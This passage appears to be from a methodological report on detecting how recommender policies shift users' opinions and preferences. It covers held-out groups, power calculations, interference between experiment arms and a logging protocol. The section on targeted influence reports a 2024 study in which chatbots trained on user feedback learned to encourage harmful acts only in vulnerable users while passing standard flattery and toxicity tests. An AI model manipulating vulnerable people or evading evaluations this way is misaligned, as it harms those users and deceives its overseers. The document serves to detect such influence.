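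These experiments mostly measured behavior, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and then surveyed 4,965 of them.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the algorithm off for people already using it had no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off.

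Neither switch affected which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

Taking people off a policy may therefore not return them to the baseline. A company that withdrew its policy from long-time readers and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the policy had never influenced them. Assigning people at random when they first join would avoid this problem. The X experiment doesn't prove that the influence is permanent, though, because the two sets of users differed from the start. About three-quarters were on the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest used the alternative.

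### How many people a held-out group needs

Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations, using the usual 5% significance level. With two groups of equal size, each needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Shift to detect | Average shift, *d* | People per group |
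|---|---|---|
| The opinion shift on X | 0.12 | 1,100 |
| A small shift in everyone | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| The same small shift, with only 29% of it visible after two weeks | 0.015 | 73,000 |
| A shift of 0.5 in 2% of people and none in the rest | 0.01 | 157,000 |

Gauthier and colleagues had about 600 people in each group when they tested the switch to the algorithm. By this formula, a sample of that size has only a 55% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12, not counting any gain from controlling for people's earlier characteristics.

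The groups don't have to be the same size. If far more people are on the policy than off it, the held-out group can be half as large as it would be with equal groups, or about 3,100 people to detect a shift of 0.05 and 78,500 to detect a shift of 0.01. An app with ten million readers would have to hold out less than 1% of them in either case.

### Influence aimed at a few people

The last row of the table describes a realistic danger. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots over repeated rounds on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded good advice, but a few vulnerable ones rewarded encouragement.

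Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It identified them from background information about each user, even when that information didn't call them gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot scored the same as before this training.

The experiment used simulated users and feedback and didn't measure lasting changes in preferences. It does show that a system can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of users without being told to look for one.

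A held-out group big enough to detect an average shift of 0.05 would probably miss a shift of 0.01. With 6,300 people per group, the chance of detecting the smaller shift is about 9%, not much higher than the 5% chance of a false alarm. Looking for a wider spread of preferences wouldn't help, because if preferences follow a bell curve, detecting the extra spread would take about 1.3 million people per group.

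Subgroup analysis works much better if the company knows which readers are likely to be vulnerable. If it could identify the vulnerable 2% in advance, it would need only 63 of them in each group, or about 3,100 people per group overall. Suppose it can only narrow the search to 5% of readers, who include four-fifths of the vulnerable ones. The average shift among that 5% is then 0.16, and the company needs about 12,300 people per group overall.

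The company could also divide its readers into 50 equal subgroups and test each one. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, it would have to use a significance level of 0.1% for each test, which requires about 6,800 people per group. This works only if one of the subgroups closely matches the vulnerable readers. It should define the subgroups using information from before the experiment, because the policy may change readers' later behavior.

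A policy that targets vulnerable readers has to treat them differently, so its choices could help the company find them. The company could run the policy on every reader's sign-up information, without showing the results to the held-out group, and pick out the readers for whom the policy would make the most unusual choices. It could then compare those in the held-out group with those outside it. This would miss any targeting that depends on what readers do after signing up.

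### How the policy reaches people who are not on it

People who use the policy can still influence people held out from it. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that someone in a comparison group may respond to posts that friends on the other system have liked. The policy can also change what creators produce. When Su and colleagues split both the users and the videos on a platform between two systems, creators in the exploration arm later made more videos that attracted an audience.

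For example, if crime leads attract more readers, newspapers may write more about crime. Suppose interest in crime would be 30% if the app didn't exist, but the extra coverage raises it to 35% in the held-out group. If interest reaches 60% among readers on the policy, the company measures an influence of 25 points, although the total is 30.

If the held-out group uses an older recommender that keeps learning from everyone's data, the new policy also affects what that recommender shows them. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias and compare several ways to reduce it.

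One theoretical model shows how large the error can be. Suppose a new recommender would raise clicks by two points directly and by four more because it collects better training data, for a true effect of six points.

| Design | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Both recommenders learn from pooled data and benefit equally | 2 |
| Each recommender learns only from its own half of the users | 4 |
| The company assigns whole countries, and a quarter of the learning crosses borders | 5 |

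When the logs are pooled, both groups share the benefit of better data, so comparing them doesn't show it. Keeping the logs separate shows only half of the benefit, because each recommender has half as much data. Assigning whole countries works better here because most of the learning stays within a country, but it makes the estimate less precise. Brennan and colleagues also consider splitting both the items and the users, which leaves each recommender with fewer items to recommend. In their simulations, all three designs reduced the bias.

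Brennan and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a real experiment that promoted recently published content in some countries. In the other countries, people engaged more with new content if their tastes overlapped with those of people in the treated countries. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

Some methods keep part of the shared data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes giving more weight to entries that a group's own algorithm was likely to produce. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, discard entries on which two advertising models disagree too much. In a simulation, they measured how far each method's ad choices differed from those of a model trained without interference. The difference was 6.61 for pooled data, 0.80 for separate logs, and 0.51 for the best filters.

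In a live test, the average cost per click was 19.58 units of local currency with the interference-free model, 20.02 with one of the filters, 10.74 with separate logs and 9.73 with pooled data. But the test lasted three days and covered one advertiser, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely, so we can't tell from it which method is best.

Filters of this kind are a poor choice for a preference-dynamics model because they remove the entries on which two policies disagree, and those entries are needed to distinguish the policy's influence from natural change. It is safer to keep all the entries and label each with the policy that produced it. The held-out group should also have a frozen policy, which can't learn from anyone else's data.

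### The cost of withholding

People in a held-out group may miss something useful. For example, Facebook's two-year experiment left some users with weaker protection against clickbait. A company can keep its safety rules in place for everyone and limit how long anyone stays in the group.

People may also quit if the reference policy serves them badly, so those who remain may differ from those who left. In the X experiment, 22.7% of participants who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. The company should follow up with people who quit, because excluding them could hide the policy's effect or create a false one.

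### A combined logging protocol

None of the studies above ran a complete program for checking a preference-dynamics model, but their methods fit together. A company could do the following:

1. **Hold out new users.** Randomly assign a small share of people to a frozen reference policy when they join, and start a new group every year. This measures a baseline that the deployed policy hasn't already influenced directly, and it keeps the baseline from going out of date.
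2. **Hold out a few whole regions.** Keep everyone in these regions on the reference policy. This reduces the influence that reaches held-out people through friends, local news and shared training data, although a small number of regions gives only a rough estimate.
3. **Give both groups the same test.** At regular intervals, show random samples from both groups the same stories and ask them the same questions about their interests. This separates changes in people from differences in what the policy shows them. Each person should take the test rarely, so that the test itself has little influence.
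4. **Randomize some recommendations for everyone else.** This provides evidence about actions the policy would otherwise avoid and helps to separate persistence from influence.
5. **Record how each entry arose.** Log the full list of options, the person's choice, the propensity, the date and the version of the policy. Without these details, the company can't reweight the data or tell one policy's effects from another's.
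6. **Reserve logs for testing.** Keep some logs from every policy out of training, including those of half the held-out group, and test each refitted model on them. This can expose a model that predicts well only under the current policy. The other half of the held-out group can supply training data about the baseline.
7. **Choose subgroups in advance.** Calculate how many people each comparison needs before the experiment starts. This makes it more likely that the company will detect influence concentrated in a few people, which an overall average would hide.
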